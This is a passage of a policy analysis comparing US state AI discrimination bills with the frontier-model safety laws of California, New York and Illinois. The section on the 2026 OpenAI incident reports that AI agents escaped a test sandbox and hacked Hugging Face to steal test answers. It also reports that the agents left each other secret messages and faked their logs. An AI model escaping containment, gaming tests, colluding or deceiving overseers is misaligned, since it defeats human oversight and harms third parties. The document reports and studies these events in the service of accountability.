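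A small-business exemption would also have been easy to add. Virginia's constitution lets a governor send a bill back with recommended amendments, but Youngkin vetoed this one. The closing paragraph of his veto message, on jobs, investment and a government that "enables and empowers innovators", suggests that he objected to the bill's whole approach and that an exemption wouldn't have saved it.

### Opponents on both sides

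Business groups had given Youngkin much of this reasoning in advance. On February 19, the day of the Senate vote and a day before the House's final vote, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked him to veto the bill. The Chamber wanted lawmakers to rely on existing laws first, and complained that nobody had worked out how the liability and assessment requirements would affect smaller businesses. R Street, a free-market think tank, called the bill "burdensome and unnecessary" in a letter and traced it to the European Union's approach to regulating technology (R Street Institute, *Virginia AI bill critics claim economy is at risk, want Youngkin veto*).

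ALEC Action (2025), the advocacy arm of a national association of conservative state legislators, argued that the bill's loose definitions could cover nearly all modern software that uses machine learning. It cited the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which says such laws punish "Little Tech" and shelter the large companies that can afford to comply. The point about small firms fits the bill's text, but the one about definitions doesn't. "Substantial factor", one of the terms ALEC Action objected to, was among the narrowest parts of the bill, and the bill excluded databases, spreadsheets and most anti-fraud tools by name.

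The arguments in these letters were standard by then, so their overlap with the veto doesn't prove that the letters caused it. Davis Polk (2025) noted that Youngkin's reasoning also mirrored parts of the executive order on AI that President Trump issued in his first week in office.

The bill also had critics on the other side. EPIC, a privacy group that had supported strong rules in Colorado, gave its position to Virginia lawmakers as "oppose unless amended" in its *Letter on H.B. 2094, Virginia High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act*. EPIC wanted people to have rights against automated decisions, so it had reason to object to a bill that could stop applying if a recruiter was involved. The drafters had narrowed the bill enough to lose EPIC's support without winning over the Chamber or the governor.

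Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025) reported that Maldonado defended the bill as one on "algorithmic fairness". In a longer statement in the supporters' article *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another*, she said it would have ensured that no one could use AI to discriminate in housing, health care, education and more. This overstates the bill, which required only some companies to take reasonable care against discrimination, and only in decisions that nobody had seriously reviewed. The same article attributes the veto to a wider campaign by technology companies and venture capital firms against AI rules.

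Before the 2026 session, with Youngkin about to leave office, Maldonado planned to reintroduce a scaled-back version of her bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Virginia Lawmaker Reveals Plan to Regulate AI in Healthcare*. LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Bills*, a partial list for that session, includes new laws on AI in student instruction and on independent organizations that verify AI systems, but it doesn't establish whether she reintroduced the discrimination bill.

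### Texas: the first bill and the second

In late 2024, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, sent interested parties a 41-page draft of the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, according to Industry Insider's *State Legislator Reveals AI Regulation Bill Draft*. The draft was closer to Colorado's act than Virginia's bill was. It would have treated a system as high-risk even if it was only a contributing factor in a consequential decision.

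He had already narrowed this by the time he filed the bill as HB 1709 on December 23. In the Texas Legislature's text of the bill, the system's output had to weigh more heavily than any other factor in the decision. The bill also left out every business that the federal Small Business Administration classes as small.

HB 1709 was strict for everyone else, in places stricter than Colorado's act. It would have put a duty of reasonable care on developers, distributors and deployers. An employer that had reason to think its program broke the rules would have had to stop using it immediately. If the program had discriminated, the employer would have had to tell both the affected people and the authorities, according to the full text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*). Meyer's (2025) *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* reported in January that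 critics thought the bill would stall American progress in AI.

On March 14, less than three months after filing HB 1709, Capriglione introduced HB 149, a replacement with the same name (date from AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)*). The Texas Legislature's text of HB 149 as filed already contained most of the cuts. It dropped the duty of care and the impact assessments for private companies, and it limited the ban on discrimination to intentional discrimination.

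The House and Senate then took out more. The March text still let people appeal a harmful AI decision and demand an explanation of it, but a House committee's version removed both rights. The March text also banned AI systems that deliberately discriminate by political viewpoint, mainly to stop online platforms from suppressing users' political speech, but the enacted law has no such ban.

| Subject | HB 1709, December 2024 | HB 149, enacted June 2025 |
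|---|---|---|
| Small businesses | Exempt | Covered |
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers, distributors and deployers | None |
| Impact assessments | Yearly, and within 90 days of a major change | None |
| Risk-management policy | Developers and deployers | None |
| Discrimination covered | Any unlawful discrimination a system creates | Only if intended |
| Notice that a person is dealing with AI | Companies with high-risk systems | Government agencies and health care providers |
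| Appeal and explanation | Yes | None |
| Social scoring | Banned for everyone | Banned for government |
| Time to fix a violation | 30 days | 60 days |
| Usual fine if not fixed | $50,000 to $100,000 | $10,000 to $12,000 |
| State AI council | Can adopt rules | Cannot issue binding rules |

The Texas law covered small businesses again because it no longer required much of them. Ackie, Flores and colleagues (2025) told employers in *Texas Joins the Fray and Enacts AI Legislation* that most of the compliance burden falls on government and very little on private business.

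The Texas act restricts how government agencies use AI, with qualifications. An agency must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, even when it's obvious. It may not use AI to give people a "social score", meaning a rating of their behavior or personal traits, if the score can lead to unjustified or unrelated mistreatment or violate their rights. It may not identify individuals from biometric data or from images gathered online without their consent, if the gathering would infringe their rights. The act doesn't count public universities or hospital districts as governmental entities. Under the Texas Legislature's enrolled text, a state agency need not carry out a duty in the act unless the legislature has set aside money for it.

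The act also creates a "regulatory sandbox", which HB 1709 had included too. A company can apply to the state's information technology department to test an AI system for up to 36 months without the licenses it would normally need. The application must describe the system, assess its benefits and possible effects on the public, and explain how the company would limit any harm. During the test, the company must report every quarter, and the state can't punish it for breaking a rule that the program has waived. The program can't waive the prohibitions in HB 149, including the one on intentional discrimination.

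### The résumé screener in Texas

In the earlier example, a program passes 50% of the men and 30% of the women, a ratio of 0.6. Under HB 149, that gap alone can't prove intent to discriminate, so the state loses if the attorney general has no other evidence.

A larger sample of 20,000 men and 20,000 women, with the pass rates unchanged, would rule out chance as the cause of the gap, but it still wouldn't show that anyone intended it.

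A harder case is an employer that sees the 0.6, understands it and keeps the program because it saves money. The act doesn't define intent. In constitutional cases the US Supreme Court has asked whether officials acted because of the harm to a group or merely in spite of it, and a Texas court that borrowed this test would probably clear the employer. An email asking the vendor for "fewer women" would be direct evidence of intent, and the pass rates would then be useful supporting evidence. Pass rates aren't enough to win a case alone, but they can help. Ackie and colleagues' statement that the law eliminates disparate impact as a theory of discrimination therefore goes slightly too far if it is taken to mean that the numbers don't matter.

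HB 149 doesn't make the program legal. It limits only what the state can do under HB 149 itself, so the women could still sue over the disparate impact under federal employment law. Since HB 149 bans only discrimination that already violates state or federal law, its main additions are a new enforcer, the attorney general, and fines that can reach $200,000 for a violation that can't be fixed.

The act makes evidence of intent hard to get. The attorney general can demand information under it only after receiving a complaint through an online portal, which did not have to open until September 1, 2026, eight months after the prohibitions took effect. The complaint must come from a "consumer", which, as in Virginia, excludes a person acting in an employment context. The attorney general can then ask for performance figures and other relevant documents, but a company will have an impact assessment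 to hand over only if it chose to write one.

HB 149 also retains a presumption from the earlier bill, HB 1709, that a defendant used "reasonable care as required under this chapter", although the chapter no longer requires reasonable care of anyone. Under HB 1709, a company had to carry out its duties to earn that presumption. A separate defense has also become broader. In March it covered a company that discovered *and cured* a violation through testing or feedback, but in the final text discovering it appears to be enough. That at least gives a cautious employer a reason to test its software, which the law does not otherwise require.

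### Who wanted the Texas bill changed?

The public record shows what Capriglione gave up much more clearly than why. When he filed HB 1709, he talked about approaching AI "with necessary care" in a press release quoted in Reform Austin's *Texas Moves To Rein In Artificial Intelligence*. The January critics wanted a weaker bill, and he introduced one in March, but the timing doesn't show who persuaded him.

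The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* of HB 149, written for a House committee, makes the change harder to understand. It says that witnesses had warned about unchecked AI systems that may "inadvertently" perpetuate bias, but the bill it describes bans only deliberate discrimination. The bill does nothing about an employer whose program inadvertently passes 30% of women and 50% of men, which is the kind of bias the witnesses had warned about.

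Capriglione filed HB 149 ten days before the Virginia veto, so he wasn't reacting to it. He also wasn't reacting to the proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, which became public in May. The change of administration in Washington that January and ordinary pressure from business are more plausible explanations, though there is no direct evidence for either.

The congressional proposal did matter to Abbott. In a message attached to the Texas Legislature's copy of the act, he noted that a state that ignored the ban could lose substantial federal funds. He said he was signing HB 149 because nobody yet knew what federal law would be, and he offered no argument for the bill's contents. If Congress passed the ban, state agencies were to protect the funding.

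### Two Republican governors

Unlike Virginia's governor, Abbott never had to decide on a duty of care. The House first passed HB 149 by 146–3 and the Senate passed its version 31–0. By then MultiState's *Despite Narrow Focus, AI Bills Stall in State Legislatures* was already calling it the "pared-back version" of the state's comprehensive bill. Fisher Phillips' *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be Texas* told employers that it added no significant new burdens. Abbott's signature shows that a Republican governor would accept an AI discrimination clause that required little of companies, but not what he would have done with HB 1709.

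The sponsors also made different concessions. Maldonado's bill kept the duty of care and the impact assessment but applied them to fewer companies. Capriglione's final bill dropped those duties but covered nearly every company that develops or uses AI in Texas, however small, and its fines were many times higher than Virginia's. If business groups had mainly feared broad coverage or large penalties, the Texas bill should have been harder to pass. Two states are limited evidence, but this suggests that business groups most wanted to avoid an ongoing obligation to look for bias and record the results.

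## What do the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws require, and how did they pass?

In Virginia and Texas, business groups seem to have fought hardest against a continuing duty to look for harm and record the results. California's first frontier bill, SB 1047, would have put a heavier duty of that kind on AI developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The frontier laws that California, New York and Illinois later enacted let developers choose their own precautions, though Illinois also requires outside audits.

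The first big test of California's law, the only one of the three in force, came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of an internal test at OpenAI and hacked another company. State officials said the law didn't require OpenAI to report the incident.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 for models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. A developer would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the whole system down before training such a model, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing. The developer would also have had to assess, before release, whether the model could cause or help cause "critical harms", such as mass deaths, and could not have released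 it if the risk was unreasonable.

The bill would have required an independent auditor to check each developer's compliance every year. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have set auditing standards and updated the list of covered models by regulation. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model. Developers would have had only 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to *California’s SB 53*, a guide to the later law by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

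A developer whose model killed or injured people, damaged property or posed an imminent risk to public safety could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat offense. For a model that took $200 million of computing to train, the maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million.

Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. But in his veto message, Newsom agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that the state might have to act alone. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used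 sensitive data. He wrote that any rules had to be based on "empirical evidence and science".

Newsom's complaint about decisions and data is odd given what came later. Colorado had enacted roughly that kind of law, one built around critical decisions, that May. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, also covers only the largest models and mostly ignores how people use them, though he had objected to both features in the earlier bill. The big difference is that SB 53 demands much less of developers, so the burden was probably a larger obstacle than the focus on size. Newsom could reply that by then he had the evidence he'd asked for.

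That evidence came from a working group he convened after the veto. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led it. The group's final product, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), came out in June 2025 and recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain the idea: the state trusts developers to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies ways to check what they say. (Cuéllar belongs to the writing group of that paper too, so it isn't an outsider's view.)

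The Assembly committee's analysis quotes the 2025 report at length. The report says policymakers and outside experts should be able to see what AI developers know about their models, and cites tobacco companies that hid their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. It recommends requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It also says lawmakers should consider what risk a model adds to those people already accept from older technology, such as search engines. It advises against relying on any single threshold to decide which models to regulate, and says the state should be able to change both what a threshold measures and the level at which it is set.

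### SB 53, step by step

SB 53 began as a much smaller bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, which the Senate passed 37–0 in May 2025. On July 9, Senator Scott Wiener rewrote it around the working group's recommendations, according to his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The May vote is therefore weak evidence of support for frontier regulation. Eight senators voted against the final bill in September.

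The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the operations used to train and fine-tune a model together when classifying it as a frontier model. A general-purpose model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 3 × 10^25 would qualify because the total is 1.1 × 10^26, although neither figure reaches the threshold alone. If the company that trained it had $2 billion in revenue, it would be a large frontier developer. With $300 million, it would be an ordinary frontier developer and have fewer duties.

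A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it handles the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The law sets no standard for the answers, so a developer could apparently meet the requirement on outside assessors by writing that it doesn't use any. The developer must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

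Every frontier developer must publish a **transparency report** by the day it releases a new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. It can put all this in its system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a model. It may black out trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of information it removed and why.

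Because the most capable models often run inside a company for months before public release, California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential and due every three months, unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule.

**Incidents.** Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident:

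- someone gets unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

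**Whistleblowers.** A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations but not of dangers that break no law. A covered employee who wins a retaliation suit can recover attorney's fees. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

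**Penalties and local rules.** Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer just over the revenue threshold. The law also overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

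Developers can be fined for failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow their frameworks. If a model helped someone make a chemical weapon that killed 60 people, SB 53 itself would impose no penalty on a developer that had followed its framework, been honest about the risks and reported the deaths on time. The victims' families could still sue under negligence law. SB 1047 would have made the deaths grounds for a penalty.

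### What the legislature took out

For a while in 2025 SB 53 was getting stronger. In July the Assembly committee amended it to require yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 so that the new industry of AI auditors had time to grow. By September the bill had gone the other way "to address opposition concerns", as the committee's later analysis puts it. Besides dropping the audits and cutting the top fine, lawmakers made these changes:

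- The revenue threshold for the heaviest duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The attorney general lost the power to update by regulation which developers the law covers. The state's technology department can now only recommend changes to the legislature, starting in 2027.
- Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of risk from internal use.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that the late amendments also narrowed which employees qualified.
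- False statements about risk became legal if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

The power to update the definition matters because, as the committee pointed out, developers are learning to train models more efficiently, so a model capable of catastrophic harm may eventually need less computing than the law's threshold. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents with models below that threshold.

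The July text counted a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people. The final text made this stricter by lowering the number to 50, but it counts only harm from a single incident and no longer includes harm spread over a "scheme, or course of conduct".

The cuts to incident reporting got less attention at the time, though the San Francisco Public Press noted that September that lawmakers had weakened the provision on reporting hacks. The July text would have required developers to report any theft of a frontier model's weights. Under the final text, they have to report a theft only if someone is hurt as a result, even if the thief is a foreign intelligence service. The July text also covered a loss of control that caused someone to lose money or property, and deception of the developer even without evidence of a greater catastrophic risk.

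The narrowed text was dated September 5. The Assembly passed the bill on September 12, and the Senate agreed to the changes on September 13. The committee said some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

### New York's two texts

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to MultiState, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs. It also covered models derived from those, which the San Francisco Public Press noted can be just as risky.

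Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on condition that it be rewritten. Her memorandum said it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. That is a reasonable complaint about a ban on "unreasonable" risk, since nobody has much experience of judging which AI models are too dangerous to release. It applies less well to the original $10 million cap on fines, which was as specific as the $1 million cap that replaced it.

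The rewrite removed the ban. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the June text and replaces it with one that follows California's law, often word for word. The opening findings are also mostly California's with the state's name changed, including the statement that AI may bring advances in "wildfire forecasting and prevention".

The remaining differences mostly make New York's version stricter:

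- A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, where California allows 15 days. The clock starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. A company that learned of one on March 1 would have to tell New York by March 4 and California by March 16.
- The framework must describe the developer's precautions "in detail".
- The state must agree to any unusual schedule for reporting on internal use. In California the developer simply picks one and tells the state.
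- A new office in the Department of Financial Services runs the program and can write rules. Large developers must file disclosure statements with it and pay for its costs, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50.
- The top fine is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but $3 million for a repeat.

New York's shorter deadline applies to the same four kinds of incident, however, so the state will hear sooner about the same rare events.

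New York's act has no whistleblower protections, although METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists them among the things that the state and European frontier laws establish. None of the act's ten sections deals with whistleblowers, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* confirms that the protections are missing. The June text already lacked them, according to the Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), so Hochul didn't bargain them away.

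Sources also disagree on the RAISE Act's start date. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives July 1, 2027, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and Davis Wright Tremaine both say enforcement starts in January 2027. The 2026 act changed the original law's effective date, and January 1, 2027 is the more reliable date.

### Illinois adds an auditor

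Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 almost unanimously. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* describes it as based on the California and New York laws and the first to require third-party audits. The audits start in 2028. California dropped an audit requirement that would have started in 2030.

Illinois's bill may have passed by such wide margins partly because California's law was already in force and New York had settled on nearly the same text. By then, large developers already had to write a framework, and Illinois mainly added a requirement that someone check it. The OpenAI hack can't explain the votes, because the public first heard of it ten days after the governor signed the bill.

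The audits will probably matter outside Illinois too. The same few companies fall under all three laws, and if they keep publishing one framework for the whole country, an auditor working under Illinois law will check the document that California and New York also rely on.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; rewritten March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
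| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes |
| Incidents to report | Four kinds, mostly involving injury or death | Same | Same |
| Outside audits | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
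| Enforcer | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |

### The hack that California didn't have to hear about

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off some of their safeguards and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computer environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet, and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

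A later investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, Mission Local reported. Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in before OpenAI had connected it to its own test, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster.

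At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, in most cases death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth is deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought the agents may have deceived OpenAI, but public reports didn't yet show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They also thought the exception for tests "designed to elicit" this behavior didn't apply, since OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill inside the sandbox. They expected it to be hardest to show that an incident that had done little damage posed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

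The state's conclusion looks less secure now than it did on August 10. The finding about faked logs, which came out in late August, is fairly direct evidence of deception. The argument about catastrophic risk is also stronger, because less than a month after disclosing the hack, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, might be capable of sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, Fortune (2026) reported. A lawyer could still argue that none of this brings a disaster with 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage materially closer. But this shows a practical problem with the law, which Arnold and Llerena also point out. The developer has to report an incident only if it was serious, but the state needs a report to find out how serious it was.

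Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He may be right, though he is not a neutral judge of his own bill. The July 2025 text of SB 53 would probably have covered the hack. It included deception of the developer without also requiring catastrophic risk, and it included a loss of control that caused financial or property damage. The legislature had removed both provisions by September 2025.

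Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and none of the incidents triggered California's SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mission Local also reports that autonomous agents connected to OpenAI hijacked a German website in May. SB 53 didn't cover that incident either.

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That fairly describes the text, but it's less clear why the state would want to hear about fewer incidents, since a report requires little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies.

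### The record so far

Nobody outside the state government and the companies can say how many reports developers have filed. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page gives developers a confidential way to submit incident reports and summaries of internal risks. Public-records law doesn't cover either. The state's first public summary of incidents, which will be anonymized, is due on January 1, 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that amended the bill, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

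Little enforcement is publicly known. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack. Then in September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its latest model releases. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on the danger of losing control of a model, but the group said it had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

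Outsiders learned as much as they did about the hack because OpenAI let investigators in and set the terms. METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess whether the company's safeguards and response were adequate. An auditor with legal powers would have had less reason to accept those limits.

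California has started to move back toward SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed. On September 18 he ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules that revive parts of the bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reported that by then he had also signed legislation on independent audits. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, was asking for a stronger SB 53.

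### Existing practice, or promises with a penalty?

One view is that these laws changed little. Brookings, a think tank, says that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claim to do. California's legislature wrote in its findings that the major developers were already publishing frontier AI frameworks voluntarily, and New York's findings repeat this. If that's right, the laws were easy to pass partly because the companies they covered were already doing most of what the laws required, while the discrimination bills would have made thousands of employers start from nothing.

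The other view is that companies are more likely to keep a promise if the state can fine them for breaking it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules, and argues that it holds developers to their safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has warned that many of them are quietly walking back their voluntary commitments, according to KQED.

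Both views are partly right, but the second depends on how the companies respond. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification. That makes it harder to weaken a framework unnoticed. But the law also gives a cautious company a reason to remove every specific promise from the next version, since it can't be penalized for breaking promises it hasn't made. A $1 million fine may not deter much either. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, it is 0.005% of a year's sales, although fines for several violations would add up.

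Nothing in SB 53's operative sections requires developers to take due care, although Brookings says the law's standard of catastrophic risk turns the safety debate into a "duty of care" that courts can evaluate. The statute mentions "due care" once, in the findings, where the legislature says that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking it. Colorado's 2026 law also dropped a duty of care and kept disclosure. But SB 53 still requires frontier developers to write down how they look for danger and to follow their own plans, while Colorado no longer requires anything similar of employers.

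The Midas Project's accusation is the best available test of the two views. It concerns a specific written commitment of the kind SB 53 was supposed to make enforceable. Checking it mainly requires comparing OpenAI's framework with what the company has published. If the accusation is accurate and Bonta does nothing, developers will have good reason to treat their frameworks as voluntary again.

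## What happened when the same legislature considered both kinds of bill?

On September 12, 2025, the California Assembly passed SB 53, the state's frontier AI safety law. The same day, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat, postponed AB 1018, her bill against discrimination by automated decision software, to 2026, and it died in the Senate that August.

Colorado, Virginia and Texas differ from California in their politics as well as in the bills they took up, so it's hard to tell from comparing the states how much a bill's subject mattered. Comparing bills within one state removes much of that difficulty, because the same governor and mostly the same legislators dealt with both kinds. But California's two kinds of bill differed in more than subject. The discrimination bills covered far more organizations, and state agencies expected them to be expensive.

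| Year | California bill | Subject | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AB 2930 | Discrimination | Senate floor; shelved August 31 |
| 2024 | SB 1047 | Frontier | Governor vetoed it in September |
| 2025 | AB 1018 | Discrimination | Senate floor; held over September 12 |
| 2025 | SB 7 | Automated decisions at work | Governor vetoed it October 13 |
| 2025 | SB 53 | Frontier | Governor signed it September 29 |
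| 2026 | AB 1018, much reduced | Discrimination | Senate floor; died August 31 |
| 2026 | SB 947 | Automated firing and discipline | Governor signed it September 30 |

### 2024: both bills fail

Zweifel-Keegan traces Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930 (2024), Colorado's act and Connecticut's 2024 bill to an earlier California proposal, AB 331. In July 2024 AB 2930 still required developers and deployers to write impact assessments. It would also have given people the right to know when a tool was in use, to opt out of it and to have it explained, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision tools* (2024).

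The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2930* (2024) shows that legislators had amended the bill seven times by mid-August. It originally covered housing, finance, legal services and more, but its final version covered only employment, and it still didn't get a vote. Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024) reported that it went to the inactive file about 15 minutes before the legislature adjourned for the year. Senator Thomas Umberg asked for the move, according to LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors*, but he probably wasn't the obstacle, because he voted for the bill's successor a year later.

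SB 1047 got one stage further than AB 2930, reaching Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it. CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, had opposed both bills, and CalChamber (2024) listed the veto and the shelving of AB 2930 among its policy wins for the year. So the frontier bill had no great advantage in 2024, when it still imposed heavy duties.

### AB 1018 and SB 53 in the same week

AB 1018 went back to covering nearly every kind of consequential decision. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Automated decision systems* (2025), a Senate floor analysis from that September, the bill would have required a company selling a résumé screener to assess it before release and every year afterward for problems including disparate impacts. Testing for disparate impacts would have revealed the gap between men and women in the earlier example. An employer using the screener would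 have had to tell applicants about it before and after the decision, and let them correct wrong data and appeal.

The bill also applied to public bodies. A county using software to screen benefits applicants would have had much the same duties as the employer.

Courts could have imposed a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. If an employer failed to notify 400 applicants and the court counted each as a separate violation, the maximum would have been $10 million, ten times SB 53's top fine for a single violation. A court would have been very unlikely to impose that much for missing notices, but an employer's lawyer would have had to mention the figure.

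That summer, AB 1018 and Senator Scott Wiener's frontier bill, SB 53, would both have required outside audits starting in 2030. New amendments to both bills appeared on September 5. The amendments to SB 53 removed the audits and cut the maximum fine by 90%. Those to AB 1018 added an exemption for generative AI systems and several smaller exemptions, shortened the period for keeping records, and listed factors for courts to consider when setting penalties. They kept the yearly assessments, the audits and the $25,000 penalty. SB 53 had given up much more of what its opponents disliked, and it passed a week later.

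Legislators showed no sign of hostility to the subject of Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1018. The Assembly passed it 50–16 in June, and Senate committees then approved it 11–2, with Wiener voting in favor, and 5–2. SB 53 passed the Assembly by a wider margin, 59–7, but AB 1018 still received nine more votes there than it needed. AB 1018 stopped because Bauer-Kahan held it back before the full Senate could vote.

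She explained in the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) that the delay would allow more time for "stakeholder engagement" and for talks with the governor's office. The second reason is probably more informative, because a legislator who has the votes and expects a signature doesn't usually wait a year. But Newsom never received the bill, so nobody knows for certain whether he would have vetoed it.

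### Who opposed AB 1018, and what it would have cost

Technology companies opposed California's AI anti-discrimination bill, and Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) credits them with helping to stop it. But most of the listed opponents came from other industries. CalMatters (2025) counted more than 70 opponents, including hospitals, banks, insurers, dentists, mortgage lenders, retailers, staffing agencies, the College Board and about a dozen local chambers of commerce. These organizations use decision software, and SB 53 would have required nothing of them unless they trained frontier models.

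It is hard to attribute all the opposition to tech lobbying, because several opponents were public bodies, including Los Angeles County and the University of California. The Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state's courts, said in its *Senate Floor Alert* (2025) that it shared the bill's goal but opposed the bill unless it was amended.

The courts were worried about losing the risk-assessment tools that judges use when they decide whether to hold a defendant before trial. Nonprofits, universities and the state of Virginia developed some of these tools. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's cost estimate, which the California Senate Rules Committee reproduces, these developers have little financial reason to meet California's requirements and might not do so. The Appropriations Committee put the cost to the Judicial Council at "likely in the hundreds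 of millions annually".

| Body | Expected cost of AB 1018 |
|---|---|
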